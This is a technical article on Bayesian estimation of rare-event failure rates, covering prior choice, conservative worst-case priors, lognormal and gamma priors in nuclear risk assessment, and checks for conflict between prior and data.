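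The index can find problems that are easy to overlook. Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body fat from 13 measurements, giving every coefficient the same apparently mild prior, and the estimates looked reasonable. But the coefficient for wrist size scored 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood, while no other coefficient scored above 0.03 for the prior. Wrists vary much less than waists, so a sensible wrist coefficient has to be larger in magnitude, and the prior had pulled it towards zero. With priors scaled to each measurement, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86.

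Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting a prior until the warnings stop. The prior in the body-fat example was a careless default, but a prior that expresses real knowledge should influence the result when data are scarce. In that case, a high score is a reason to examine that knowledge.

### Why failure-free testing is not enough

For very low failure rates, the prior matters so much because no practical amount of testing can replace it. Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that engineers could not demonstrate the reliability that some critical software was supposed to have. They recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the earlier paper grew out of requirements for failure probabilities below one in a billion per hour.

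Testing alone takes too long to establish a very low failure rate. Suppose an analyst with no view about the rate starts from a flat prior. After t hours without a failure, the estimated rate is 1/t, and the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A year without a failure gives only an even chance of another. Bringing the estimate down to one in a billion per hour would take a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need 114 years. An analyst who reports a rate that low after 10,000 hours of testing must have started with a prior worth almost a billion failure-free hours.

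Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including models that project how reliability grows as engineers fix faults, models of a system's structure, and arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that each supports only limited claims, and that combining them supports stronger claims but does not solve the problem.

Real failures do not necessarily help either. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, point out that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the earlier data obsolete, so the record for the current design is always free of failures. Conjugate priors are harmless when there are enough data to override them, but with a record like this, they argue, any choice of prior family is questionable.

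### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference does not require the assessor to choose a family of prior distributions. The assessor states only the beliefs the evidence can justify, such as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below some value. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method finds the one that gives the worst answer once the data are taken into account. If that answer is still acceptable, the conclusion does not depend on anything the assessor left unstated.

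Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider software that runs only on demand, such as a reactor's protection system. They want to show a 99% probability that the software will handle its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior on the failure probability, the chance of handling the next m demands after k successes and no failures is (k + 1)/(k + m + 1), so 4,602 successes are enough.

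They then keep only three facts about the uniform prior. The failure probability has a one-in-a-million chance of being below one in a million, a 99-in-a-million chance of lying between that and 1 in 10,000, and a 99.99% chance of being higher. Under the least favourable prior that fits these facts, the software needs 46,861 successes, about ten times as many.

Solving their equations for this case shows why. The worst prior puts all of the 99.99% on a single failure probability of about 2.4 in 10,000. A much higher value would affect the result less, because software that bad would almost certainly have failed during the test. A much lower value would add little risk of failure in the next 46 demands. Software with the chosen value would pass the test only about once in 68,000 attempts, but the prior gives that value so much weight that it still has nearly 90% of the posterior probability.

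The gap narrows once failures occur. With one failure, the total number of demands needed is 9,229 under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the worst one. With nine failures, the totals are 46,239 and 245,460, still a factor of five apart. As the assessor specifies more and more ranges, the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. The difference between the two answers therefore measures how much a result depends on the details an analyst filled in when choosing a full prior.

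*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) derives similar bounds for a Poisson rate with no observed events. To apply them to the severe accident, suppose the experts will commit only to a 95% probability that the rate is below 4 in 10,000 per year, the top of their 90% range. After ten years without an accident, the posterior means consistent with this statement run from zero to about 2.3 in 1,000 per year. The upper bound is 23 times the estimate from the gamma prior. It comes from a prior that puts the remaining 5% on a rate of about one accident in ten years, which ten years without an accident do little to rule out.

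The data also affect this upper figure more. After 100 quiet years it falls to about 6 in 10,000, while the gamma estimate falls by only 2%. The quiet years eliminate high rates that the experts' statement allowed but the gamma prior had already made very unlikely.

### Are worst-case priors too artificial?

One objection is that nobody believes such a prior, because it puts nearly all the probability on a few exact values and none on the values between them. It can also give extreme answers. If the assessor specifies only two ranges and the software fails even once, the guaranteed probability of handling future demands is zero, however many demands the software has handled before.

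Salako and Muhammad reply that the stated probabilities describe the assessor's beliefs, and the worst prior is meant only to show what those probabilities fail to exclude. On this view, an answer of zero means the assessor has not given a reason to rule out very unreliable software. They recommend specifying at least three ranges, which requires strong evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

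This is a good reply when a regulator has to decide whether a safety claim is justified. An assessor who finds the worst prior absurd can explain why and, if evidence supports the reason, add it as another constraint. The reply is weaker when someone needs a best estimate, for example to compare the costs of two designs, because the worst case does not show which of the permitted priors is most plausible.

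No single prior is conservative for every purpose. With a uniform prior, a 99% chance of handling 46 more demands requires 4,602 successes, as does an 82% chance of handling 1,000 more. The worst-case requirement rises from 46,861 successes for the first target to 51,882 for the second, because a different prior is least favourable. The search for the worst case varies only the prior and assumes that demands succeed or fail independently. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect on the conservative results.

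## Why do wide lognormal priors give estimates driven by their upper tail?

Nuclear analysts often record an expert's judgment about the rate of a rare failure as a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a normal distribution. They describe the distribution by its median, which the true rate is equally likely to be above or below, and its error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. A median of 0.001 per year with an error factor of 10 means a 5% chance that the rate is above 0.01 and, by symmetry on the logarithmic scale, a 5% chance that it is below 0.0001.

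This format suits the way people think about rare events. An engineer who has never seen a certain pipe break may be able to give a rough figure and say it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Hardly anyone can state a mean directly, because that requires averaging over every possible rate. The format also suits fault trees, where analysts multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together, because the product of independent lognormal quantities is also lognormal and its median is the product of their medians.

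According to Lewis and colleagues, WASH-1400 fitted a lognormal to nearly every set of data and used one wherever a distribution had to be guessed. In some of the fits, all the data points lay on one side of the curve. Lewis and colleagues still accepted the practice because they thought the fits were unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two or three. That is reasonable for the middle of a distribution, where the data are, but the mean of a wide lognormal depends on rates far above the middle.

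### How the mean moves away from the median

If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the rate, then:

error factor = exp(1.645σ)

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

The share of a lognormal prior's mean that comes from rates above the 95th percentile is Φ(σ − 1.645), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural log of the rate and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The 1.645 is the 95th percentile of that standard normal distribution. Replacing it with the 99th percentile, 2.326, gives the share from the top 1% of rates.

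| Error factor | σ | Mean divided by median | Share of mean from top 5% | Share of mean from top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 16% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 40% | 18% |
| 30 | 2.07 | 8.5 | 66% | 40% |
| 100 | 2.80 | 50 | 88% | 68% |

An expert who gives a median of 1 in 10,000 per year and an error factor of 100 probably thinks of the event as very rare. But a lognormal fitted to those two numbers has a mean of about 1 in 200 per year. Two-thirds of that mean comes from the top 1% of the distribution, where the event happens at least once every 15 years on average. The expert may never have considered rates that high, and those rates are in the estimate because the analyst chose a lognormal.

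The mean is also very sensitive to the expert's estimate of the 95th percentile. If the expert raises it from 30 to 60 times the median, the mean rises from 8.5 to 22 times the median. Once the error factor exceeds about 220, the mean is above the 95th percentile, so the headline estimate lies outside the expert's 90% range.

For the severe accident, the lognormal prior with the experts' 90% range has an error factor of 31. Ten quiet years lower its mean by about 5%, compared with 0.2% for the gamma prior, and 100 quiet years lower it by about 22%, compared with 2%. The lognormal's mean falls more because the prior gives more weight to very high rates, which are the first to become implausible when no accidents occur. Its median hardly changes after ten quiet years, so the 5% fall is little evidence of a change in the rates the experts considered most likely.

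### No small breaks in 2,102 reactor-years

With a longer record, the lower tail matters too. The NRC's parameter-estimation handbook shows this with a small-break loss-of-coolant accident, in which water escapes through a small break in a reactor's cooling system. Reactors have had few pipe breaks. According to a later NRC account, WASH-1400 based its pipe-break frequencies mainly on data from oil and gas pipelines.

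The handbook's prior is lognormal, with a median of 0.001 per reactor-year and an error factor of 10, so its mean is 0.00266. The record contains no events in 2,102 reactor-years. A lognormal prior is not conjugate, so the analyst has to compute the posterior mean numerically:

posterior mean = ∫ λ e^(−λt) f(λ) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt) f(λ) dλ

Here f is the prior density, t is the exposure, and e^(−λt) is the probability of no events if the rate is λ. The result is 3.5 in 10,000 per year, about an eighth of the prior mean.

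To avoid the integration, an analyst can replace the lognormal prior with a gamma prior that has the same mean and variance. Its shape is 1/(exp(σ²) − 1) = 0.164, and its pseudo-exposure is 0.164/0.00266, or 62 years. The posterior mean is then 0.164/(62 + 2,102), or 7.6 in 100,000 per year, which is less than a quarter of the lognormal answer. The 5th percentile of the gamma posterior is 3.4 × 10⁻¹² per year, or one small break in about 290 billion years.

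The next table compares the two priors before and after the update.

| Distribution (events per million reactor-years) | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal prior | 100 | 1,000 | 2,660 | 10,000 |
| Gamma prior | 0.00012 | 150 | 2,660 | 14,000 |
| Lognormal posterior | 44 | 250 | 350 | 990 |
| Gamma posterior | 0.0000034 | 4.3 | 76 | 410 |

The 95th percentiles of the two priors are fairly close, but their 5th percentiles differ by a factor of nearly a million. The lognormal's long upper tail gives it a large variance, and a gamma distribution with the same mean can match that variance only if its shape parameter is far below one. Its density then rises without limit as the rate approaches zero. The gamma prior therefore gives a 22% chance that the rate is below one in a million per year, compared with less than one in two million under the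 lognormal prior.

Before the update, this difference doesn't affect the mean, because rates near zero contribute almost nothing to it. The event-free record changes that. If the true rate were 0.01 per year, the chance of 2,102 years without an event would be less than one in a billion, so the update removes nearly all the weight from such rates. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance would be 99.8%, so the update leaves the relative weights of very low rates almost as they were in the prior. The posterior mean then depends heavily on the lower tail, where the two priors disagree. (Whether the record also conflicts with the prior is a separate question.)

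*Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (Xue, Zito and Miller, 2024) shows that beta priors for small probabilities have the same problem. If an analyst keeps the mean at 0.001 and reduces the sum of the two parameters to try to make the prior vaguer, most of the probability moves towards zero and the mean ends up far out in the upper tail. Xue and colleagues warn that some models may be forcing probabilities to be essentially zero without their designers intending it. They suggest fixing the variance or the parameter sum, then choosing the beta distribution with the highest density at the value the analyst has in mind.

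### A better conversion

In Kasperek, in *Simple Bayesian Updating by Cross-Entropy Minimization*, the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland has an alternative to matching the variance. Kasperek keeps the lognormal's mean and picks the gamma shape a that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two priors. The shape solves:

ln(a) − ψ(a) = σ²/2

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Kasperek also gives simple bounds, which put the shape between 1/σ² and 2/σ².

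For the small-break prior, the equation gives a shape of 0.63 and a pseudo-exposure of about 235 years. The posterior mean is 2.7 in 10,000 per year, much closer to the 3.5 in 10,000 given by the lognormal prior. The 5th percentile is about 3 in a million, which is still about 15 times too low but no longer implausible.

Kasperek tried the method on the plant's whole database of component failures. The calculated frequency of core damage rose by only 3.7%, although one failure rate in twenty fell by more than 60% and another one in twenty rose by more than 45%. The 5th percentiles fell by more than half on average. (Some of these changes came from a separate adjustment to the source data.)

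Numerical integration avoids the conversion, but Lin and Johnson point out that it has its own errors because the software divides a continuous curve into discrete steps. In some applications, they found significant differences between the posterior means from numerical updates and those from converted priors. Finer steps can make the numerical error small, but more precise arithmetic does not remove the error from a poor conversion.

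The lognormal answer may also be wrong. It follows from the expert's two numbers and an assumed curve, but the expert may believe that small breaks are almost impossible in a well-maintained plant. An analyst who expects an event-free record should therefore ask the expert about very low rates as carefully as about high ones.

### The dispute over medians and means

WASH-1400 reported the medians of its lognormal distributions, and critics objected that it should have reported means. Some readers had mistaken the medians for means and concluded that the study predicted lower failure rates than it did. Lewis and colleagues thought this "should not have been a major issue", because anyone who knows the median and spread of a lognormal can calculate its mean. They saw the problem as unclear writing.

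That answer works only if the spread is right. WASH-1400 gave its results an error factor of 5, which makes the mean 1.6 times the median. The panel judged 5 too small but did not propose another figure. With the same median, an error factor of 10 would make the mean 2.7 times the median, and an error factor of 30 would make it 8.5 times. A reader who calculated the mean from the published median and spread would therefore have underestimated it.

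The spread and the level can also be wrong in opposite directions. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the panel's findings with earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body. It concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13 but that the mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12. If the factor of 13 applies to the ratio between the top and bottom of the range, the median would have to fall about 35-fold to satisfy both conclusions.

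The panel criticised one use of medians much more severely. WASH-1400 estimated the probability that three adjacent control rods would all fail, each of which had about a one in 10,000 chance of failing. Its lower bound, one in a trillion, assumed that the rods failed independently. Its upper bound, one in a million, assumed that all three would fail in 1% of the cases where one did. The study took the geometric mean of the bounds, one in a billion, which is the median of a lognormal centred between them. The panel wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the bounds would have been hundreds of times higher.

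Reporting the lognormal's mean would not have solved the problem. If the bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the error factor is 1,000 and the mean is nearly seven in a million, well above the upper bound. For cases with so little data, the panel preferred to publish bounds without a single estimate, provided they were narrow enough to be useful.

The same dispute arose over earthquake risk. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, EPRI and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory separately assessed the hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, recount a 1992 analysis by Cornell, who found that the two studies had broadly similar medians. Livermore's means were significantly higher because its uncertainty ranges were wider. Cornell suggested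 correcting a study with a poorly supported range by multiplying its median by a mean-to-median ratio from better studies. This replaces the doubtful upper tail with one based on the better studies, so it helps only if those studies faced similar uncertainty.

There is also a good argument for using the mean. A National Academies review compares two models of a region whose faults are poorly known. One treats earthquakes as random across the region, and the other includes an uncertain number of faults with uncertain positions. The mean hazard is about the same in both, but the percentiles differ greatly because the second model counts much more of the uncertainty as lack of knowledge. The median is a percentile, so it can depend on how the analyst classifies the uncertainty.

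The choice of average also matters when combining several experts' estimates. If one expert says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 100,000, their geometric mean is 1 in 10,000 and their arithmetic mean is about 1 in 2,000. When the NRC collected expert estimates of loss-of-coolant accident frequencies, the method of combining them affected the group results more than anything else. Geometric means stayed near the panel's medians, while arithmetic means and mixtures of the experts' distributions gave significantly higher means and 95th percentiles. The NRC did not recommend one set of estimates for every use, but its analysts started from the geometric means in a later update.

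### Which figure a decision needs

The mean is the right figure for most decisions about expected harm. An analyst who is unsure of the annual rate λ finds the probability of an event in the next year by averaging 1 − e^(−λ) over the possible rates. When those rates are small, this average is almost exactly the mean of λ. At an error factor of 100, an insurer that set premiums from the median would collect about 2% of its expected losses.

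For other decisions, a percentile is more useful. If a regulator requires 95% confidence that small breaks happen less than once in 1,000 reactor-years, the 95th percentile must be below that rate. The lognormal posterior for small breaks just meets this requirement, with a 95th percentile of 990 per million reactor-years. The median is useful for comparing the central judgments of different experts or studies, because a long upper tail hardly affects it.

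A critic might object to basing decisions on a mean when two-thirds of it comes from rates the expert never considered. A good response is to show the expert the rate at the prior's 99th percentile and ask whether the evidence allows it. If there is a sound physical reason to exclude higher rates, doing so lowers the mean by about 40% at an error factor of 30. Using the median instead doesn't answer the objection, since the high rates would cause just as much harm if they were real.

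Analysts should therefore publish the mean with the median, the 5th and 95th percentiles, the distribution type, and the share of the mean that comes from values above the 95th percentile. The mean-to-median ratio alone is not enough, because Aldama-Bustos and Douglas found only a moderate correlation between that ratio, calculated for ground motion, and the overall spread in 30 earthquake assessments. They recommend routinely documenting the total uncertainty, but warn that comparing results with earlier studies can tempt analysts to anchor on those studies.

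If the record contains no events, the analyst should also publish the result under a prior with a different lower tail. For small breaks, the two results are 350 and 76 per million reactor-years, and a reader who saw both would know to ask which prior better matched the experts' beliefs about very low rates.

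## How is a conflict between prior and data detected?

In the earlier example, a prior worth five pseudo-events in 50 pseudo-years is combined with a plant record of 20 events in 50 years. The posterior mean is 0.25 per year, which fits neither source well. It lies above the prior's 90% range (0.04 to 0.18) and near the bottom of the 95% confidence interval from the plant's record alone (0.24 to 0.62). The conjugate formula produces this estimate without checking whether the prior and the data agree.

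Prior-data conflict occurs when the data support values of the rate that have little probability under the prior. Statisticians check for it by calculating how surprising the data would have been to someone who believed the prior.

### A wrong prior or a wrong model

Data can be surprising because the prior is wrong or because the data model is wrong. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, distinguish prior-data conflict from a failure of the data model, in which the data would be surprising at every value of the rate. They advise checking the model first and the prior only if the model passes, because more data will eventually outweigh a bad prior but cannot repair a wrong model.

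Suppose the plant has five events in 50 years, the number that the prior mean implies, but all five fall in the same year. If events were independent and the rate constant, the chance of this would be 1 in 6.25 million. No prior for the rate could explain it, because the problem is the Poisson assumption. One fault may have caused all five events.

*Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (Evans and Zheng, 2026) describes the general form of this test. Given the total number of events, the Poisson model implies that each event is equally likely to fall in any of the observed periods, which are of equal length. A marked departure from this pattern suggests that the rate changed or that the events were not independent.

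### The prior predictive distribution

To judge whether a total of 20 events is surprising, the analyst compares it with the prior predictive distribution, which takes three steps to simulate:

1. Draw a rate λ from the prior.
2. Draw a number of events from the Poisson distribution with that rate and the planned exposure t.
3. Repeat many times and record how often each number comes up.

For a gamma prior the simulation is unnecessary. Averaging the Poisson probability over the prior means integrating λ^(a+n−1) e^(−(b+t)λ), which has a known answer, and the result is a negative binomial distribution:

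P(n events) = [Γ(a + n) / (n! Γ(a))] × [b/(b + t)]^a × [t/(b + t)]ⁿ

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The mean is at/b, and the variance is the mean times (1 + t/b). The variance exceeds the Poisson value because it includes uncertainty about the rate.

In the example, a is 5 and both b and t are 50, so the mean is five events and the variance is ten. The most probable totals are three and four, each with a probability of about 14%, and the probability of 20 or more is 0.08%.

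### From Box's check to the total count

George Box proposed in 1980 that analysts compare the observed data with the prior predictive distribution and question their assumptions if the data fall far out in its tails. The US Air Force Institute of Technology recommends this check to managers of test programmes to find priors inconsistent with test results.

Box's check tests the prior and the model jointly, so a bad result does not show which of them is wrong. The five events in one year would look very improbable as a data set even though their total fits the prior perfectly. Evans and Moshonov therefore apply the check only to a minimal sufficient statistic, the most compact summary of the data that keeps all their information about the unknown parameter. For Poisson counts, this is the total. They prove that once the total is known, the probabilities of the remaining details do not depend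 on the prior, so those details can reveal a faulty model but not a faulty prior.

Their measure of surprise is a tail probability. If m(n) is the prior predictive probability of n events, then:

conflict p-value = total probability of all counts N for which m(N) ≤ m(observed count)

This gives a p-value of 0.0008 for 20 events, a clear conflict, and 0.73 for five. Evans and Moshonov's own example has ten trials and a Beta(5, 20) prior, which puts most of its weight on probabilities below one half. The p-value is 0.0001 for nine successes and 0.74 for one.

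An estimate from few data can be far from the truth by chance, and the prior predictive distribution allows for this. With normal data, for instance, it adds the sampling variance of the estimate to the variance of the prior, so the estimate has to be further from the prior mean before it counts as surprising. Checking whether the observed rate lies in the tail of the prior itself would ignore this sampling error and produce false alarms.

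### What the nuclear handbook advises

The NRC's parameter-estimation handbook includes a similar check in its guidance on model validation. If the observed rate is well above the prior mean, the analyst calculates the prior predictive probability of at least as many events as occurred; if it is well below, the probability of that many or fewer. A small probability means the data are inconsistent with the prior. The handbook gives the negative binomial formula for gamma priors and suggests simulation for other priors.

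Nuclear analysts can apply the same idea to a whole risk assessment. Martz and Picard (1998), in *On comparing PRA results with operating experience*, calculate the predictive probability of a plant's operating record given its risk assessment. They use only data that the assessment did not include, which matters because a prior built partly from a record tends to agree with that record.

The handbook's one-sided probability and Evans and Moshonov's p-value are identical for 20 events, but they can differ sharply. Suppose an analyst gives a failure probability a uniform prior and then observes one failure in 1,000 demands. Every total from 0 to 1,000 is equally probable under this prior, so Evans and Moshonov's p-value is 1. The one-sided probability of no more than one failure is 0.002. An analyst who really believed that a failure probability of 90% was as plausible as one of 10% should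 find the result surprising, but only the one-sided probability is low enough to indicate a conflict.

The p-value also depends on the test's stopping rule. If the analyst had planned to test until the first failure, and that failure came on demand 1,000, the posterior would be the same. But Evans and Moshonov's formula would give a p-value of 0.001, because half of the prior predictive probability is on a failure at the first demand. They respond that the uniform prior is not sensible for this design, since it gives weight to failure probabilities around zero, at which the test might never end. Either way, an assessor who reports a conflict p-value should also report the planned stopping rule.

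### What happens as data accumulate

Evans (2019), in *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning*, summarises a theorem that Evans and Jang proved in 2011. Under general conditions, as the amount of data grows, the conflict p-value converges to:

prior probability of all rates λ for which prior density(λ) ≤ prior density(true rate)

With unlimited data, the check gives the prior probability of all values that are no more plausible under the prior than the true value. It therefore measures how far out in the prior's tails the true value lies.

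If the plant's true rate is 0.4 per year, the p-value for the example prior approaches a limit of about 0.00002 as data accumulate. It would fall from 0.0008 after 50 years with 20 events to 0.00003 after 500 years with 200 events, but the posterior mean would rise from 0.25 to 0.37, close to the true rate. The evidence of a conflict grows stronger while the conflict's effect on the estimate shrinks, so an analyst cannot tell from the p-value alone whether the conflict matters.

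### Measuring how far beliefs move

In *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016) measure the change in belief with a divergence between the prior and the posterior, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then find the probability that data drawn from the prior predictive distribution would produce a divergence at least as large. This comparison is necessary because any informative data set changes beliefs to some extent.

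The divergence check gives the same answer however the analyst expresses the data, whereas Evans and Moshonov's p-value for continuous measurements can change if the analyst takes logarithms first. Counts don't have this problem, because relabelling a count leaves its probability unchanged. As the data set grows, the divergence check approaches a limit like Evans and Jang's, except that it measures the prior density relative to the Jeffreys prior. The Jeffreys prior therefore cannot conflict with a large data set.

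*Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (Nott, Seah and colleagues, 2019) describes a later method that tests one feature of the prior at a time. The analyst places the prior in a larger family and calculates how quickly the probability of the data rises as the prior begins to move within that family. A rate that is large compared with what is expected under the original prior indicates a conflict.

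The simplest expansion mixes a small amount of a second prior into the original. The statistic is then the probability of the data under the second prior divided by their probability under the original, minus one. For example, a second prior with half a pseudo-event in five pseudo-years makes 20 events in 50 years about 18 times as probable as the original prior does, and the p-value is again 0.0008.

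Other expansions can test the shape of the prior's tails, which is hard to elicit. Nott and colleagues tested a common prior for regression coefficients by varying only its tail weight. In simulations with fewer coefficients than observations, their check sometimes detected a wrong tail more often than a specialised test did, but it did worse with more coefficients than observations. For rare events, a similar expansion could test whether a lognormal prior's upper tail is too long or too short, given enough events to reveal the difference.

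### Five diagnostics built from the same numbers

Software now makes these checks routine. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, presents a package for the statistics language R that reports five conflict diagnostics, mainly for clinical trials. By default, it replaces both the prior and the likelihood with normal distributions. If the prior has mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the data give an estimate μ₂ with standard error σ₂, the package starts from:

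z = (μ₂ − μ₁) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

- **Box p-value:** the probability that a standard normal variable is at least as far from zero as z.
- **S-value:** minus the base-2 logarithm of that p-value.
- **Surprise index:** the distance between μ₁ and μ₂ divided by σ₁ alone.
- **Information divergence:** the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the normalised likelihood.
- **Bhattacharyya overlap:** a measure that runs from zero for distributions with no overlap to one for identical distributions.

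Penn points out that these five measures are not independent evidence, since they all depend on the distance between the two means and on the two spreads. In practice they may overlap even more. For a trial with 18 responses in 40 patients and a prior mean of 0.35, Penn reports a surprise index of 0.786, which is the value of z. The published formula for the index gives 1.0.

The next table compares the checks for the example prior. The last column assumes the usual standard error for a rate, which is the square root of the count, divided by the exposure.

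| Events in 50 years | Posterior mean (per year) | One-sided | Evans and Moshonov | Divergence | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.031 | 0.12 | 0.070 | – |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.003 |

With 20 events, every method detects a conflict. With 12, the exact methods give p-values below the customary 5% threshold, but the normal approximation does not. With no events, even the exact methods give different results, because they use different rules for which high counts are as surprising as zero. The normal approximation can't be used in that case because its standard error is zero.

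The normal approximation is worst for the events that most need a check. If the experts' rate is 1 in 10,000 per year and one severe accident occurs in ten years, z is about 1 and the p-value is 0.32, which suggests no conflict. But at that rate, the exact probability of at least one accident in ten years is 0.001, and the surprise index is about 700. A normal distribution cannot represent a count of one because it treats a rate of zero as well within the margin of error.

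The package has an option that uses the exact negative binomial distribution for gamma priors and counts, and analysts of rare events should always select it. Penn has not yet measured how often the diagnostics raise false alarms. (How much any check can reveal from zero events or one is a separate problem.)

### What to do about a conflict

Before changing anything, the analyst should check whether the conflict affects the answer. Evans and Moshonov suggest repeating the analysis with a noninformative prior and ignoring the conflict if the difference has no practical importance. For 20 events in 50 years, the Jeffreys prior gives 0.41 per year and the informative prior gives 0.25, so the conflict matters. For 200 events in 500 years, the estimates are 0.40 and 0.37, a difference that would change few decisions. Nott and colleagues (2019) argue that even then a conflict deserves attention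 because it may reveal a mistake in the elicitation.

Once a conflict is detected, its cause can be hard to find if the rate is the sum of several parts. Evans and Zheng discuss particle experiments in which detectors count new particles and background noise together. If the total conflicts with the priors, the prior for either the new particles or the background could be wrong, so Evans and Zheng suggest a separate experiment to measure the background alone. An analyst whose accident rate combines several experts' estimates has the same difficulty and may need separate records for each component.

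A conflict does not always need repair. Penn tests a sceptical prior centred on a 20% response rate against a trial in which 45% of patients responded, and finds a mild conflict (p = 0.026). The prior was deliberately pessimistic, so this conflict is not evidence against the experts' actual views.

Evans and Moshonov consider collecting more data a scientifically justifiable response to a conflict, because enough data make the prior irrelevant. By their formula, with a Beta(5, 20) prior, it takes 357 trials to guarantee that the posterior mode is within 0.05 of the one from a uniform prior, whatever the results. For a severe accident, collecting comparable data could take thousands of years, so the analyst usually has to reconsider the prior.

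Many Bayesians object to this because the prior is supposed to express belief before the data. An analyst who adjusts the prior to fit the data and then updates it with the same data has used them twice, so the estimate will look more certain than it should. Some go further and say that a prior needs no check if it honestly reports someone's beliefs. Evans and Moshonov reply that readers of an analysis still benefit from knowing about a conflict, even if the analyst keeps the prior. This is especially true for a regulator, who has no reason to share the expert's beliefs.

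Nott and colleagues use an example to answer the objection that revising a prior after finding a conflict uses the data twice. An analyst builds a prior from an earlier experiment, finds a conflict with the new data, and learns on investigating that the earlier data were misreported. Correcting the prior is then clearly legitimate, even though the new data prompted it. The argument is convincing because the correction rests on evidence that the analyst could have found without the new data. It offers much less support for an expert who simply raises the estimate after seeing 20 events.

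For cases with no such discovery, Evans and Jang propose that the analyst list progressively weaker replacement priors before seeing any data. A weaker prior is one that would produce fewer conflicts (half as many, for example). If the original prior conflicts with the data, the analyst uses the first prior on the list that does not. The table shows a simple list for the plant with 20 events in 50 years, with the prior mean held at 0.1 per year.

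| Pseudo-events | Pseudo-exposure (years) | Conflict p-value | Posterior mean (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.0008 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.026 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.052 | 0.37 |

With a 5% threshold, the analyst would adopt the last prior and report 0.37, but with a 1% threshold they would adopt the third and report 0.35.

Evans maintains that the final prior does not, strictly speaking, depend on the data, because the analyst fixed every candidate beforehand. Nott and colleagues, including Evans, concede a weak dependence, which is more accurate because the analyst still uses the data to choose among the candidates. With a fixed list, the analyst cannot invent a prior to produce a preferred answer, and must say in advance how much surprise would justify abandoning the experts' view. A prior with heavy tails or a vague component incorporates that decision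 into a single distribution, so the estimate shifts gradually and no threshold is needed.

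## Can zero events or one event reveal a conflict?

Twenty events in 50 years were enough to show a conflict with the plant's prior. Assessors of severe accidents usually have one event or none. With so few events, a conflict check has low power, meaning a low probability of signalling a conflict when the prior is wrong. The figures below are original calculations from the formulas already given, unless a source is named.

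### How long a record must stay empty

An analyst who expected several events and saw none might suspect that the expert's rate was too high. Under a gamma prior with shape a and pseudo-exposure b, the probability of no events in an exposure t is:

P(0) = [b/(b + t)]^a

This is also the p-value of the one-sided check in the NRC's handbook. The expected number of events is at/b, so the p-value falls to 5% when:

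expected events = a × (20^(1/a) − 1)

The last column of the table converts this into years for a prior mean of 1 in 10,000 per year.

| Shape of the prior | Events the analyst must have expected | Years without an event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 2 million |
| 1 | 19 | 190,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 41,000 |
| rate known exactly | 3.0 | 30,000 |

The bottom row is the "rule of three". If the rate λ is certain, the probability of no events is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt is about 3. Statisticians usually apply the rule in reverse. After t years without an event, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/t.

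The rule of three works as a conflict check only for an expert who claims to know the rate exactly. The severe-accident experts claim to know much less about it. Their prior, with a shape of 0.5, gives an 8% chance that the rate is below one in a million per year, so even a million years without an accident would have a probability of about 7%.

Also, a record with no events can show only that a prior is too high. In safety work the greater worry is a prior that is too low, which such a record cannot reveal, however long it is.

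### A check that always passes

Evans and Moshonov's check, which adds up the probabilities of all counts no more probable than the observed one, does even worse. Under a gamma prior, the probabilities of neighbouring counts are related by:

P(n + 1) / P(n) = [(a + n)/(n + 1)] × [t/(b + t)]

If the shape a is 1 or less, the first factor is at most 1 and the second is below 1. Each count is therefore less probable than the one before it, which makes zero the most probable count. When no events are observed, the check adds up the probabilities of all possible counts and returns a p-value of 1. For the severe accident, it would return 1 whether ten years or ten billion years had passed without one.

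More data do not help reveal a conflict when the true rate is very low, because the prior's density is highest near zero and such a rate always looks highly plausible. A p-value of 1 would be defensible for a prior meant to contain little information, but the experts' prior carries as much information as 5,000 years of observation.

With a shape of 5, the check can flag a record with no events only if the analyst expected about seven. The one-sided check needs an expected count of only 4.1, so it is the better choice for such a record.

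### The missing small breaks

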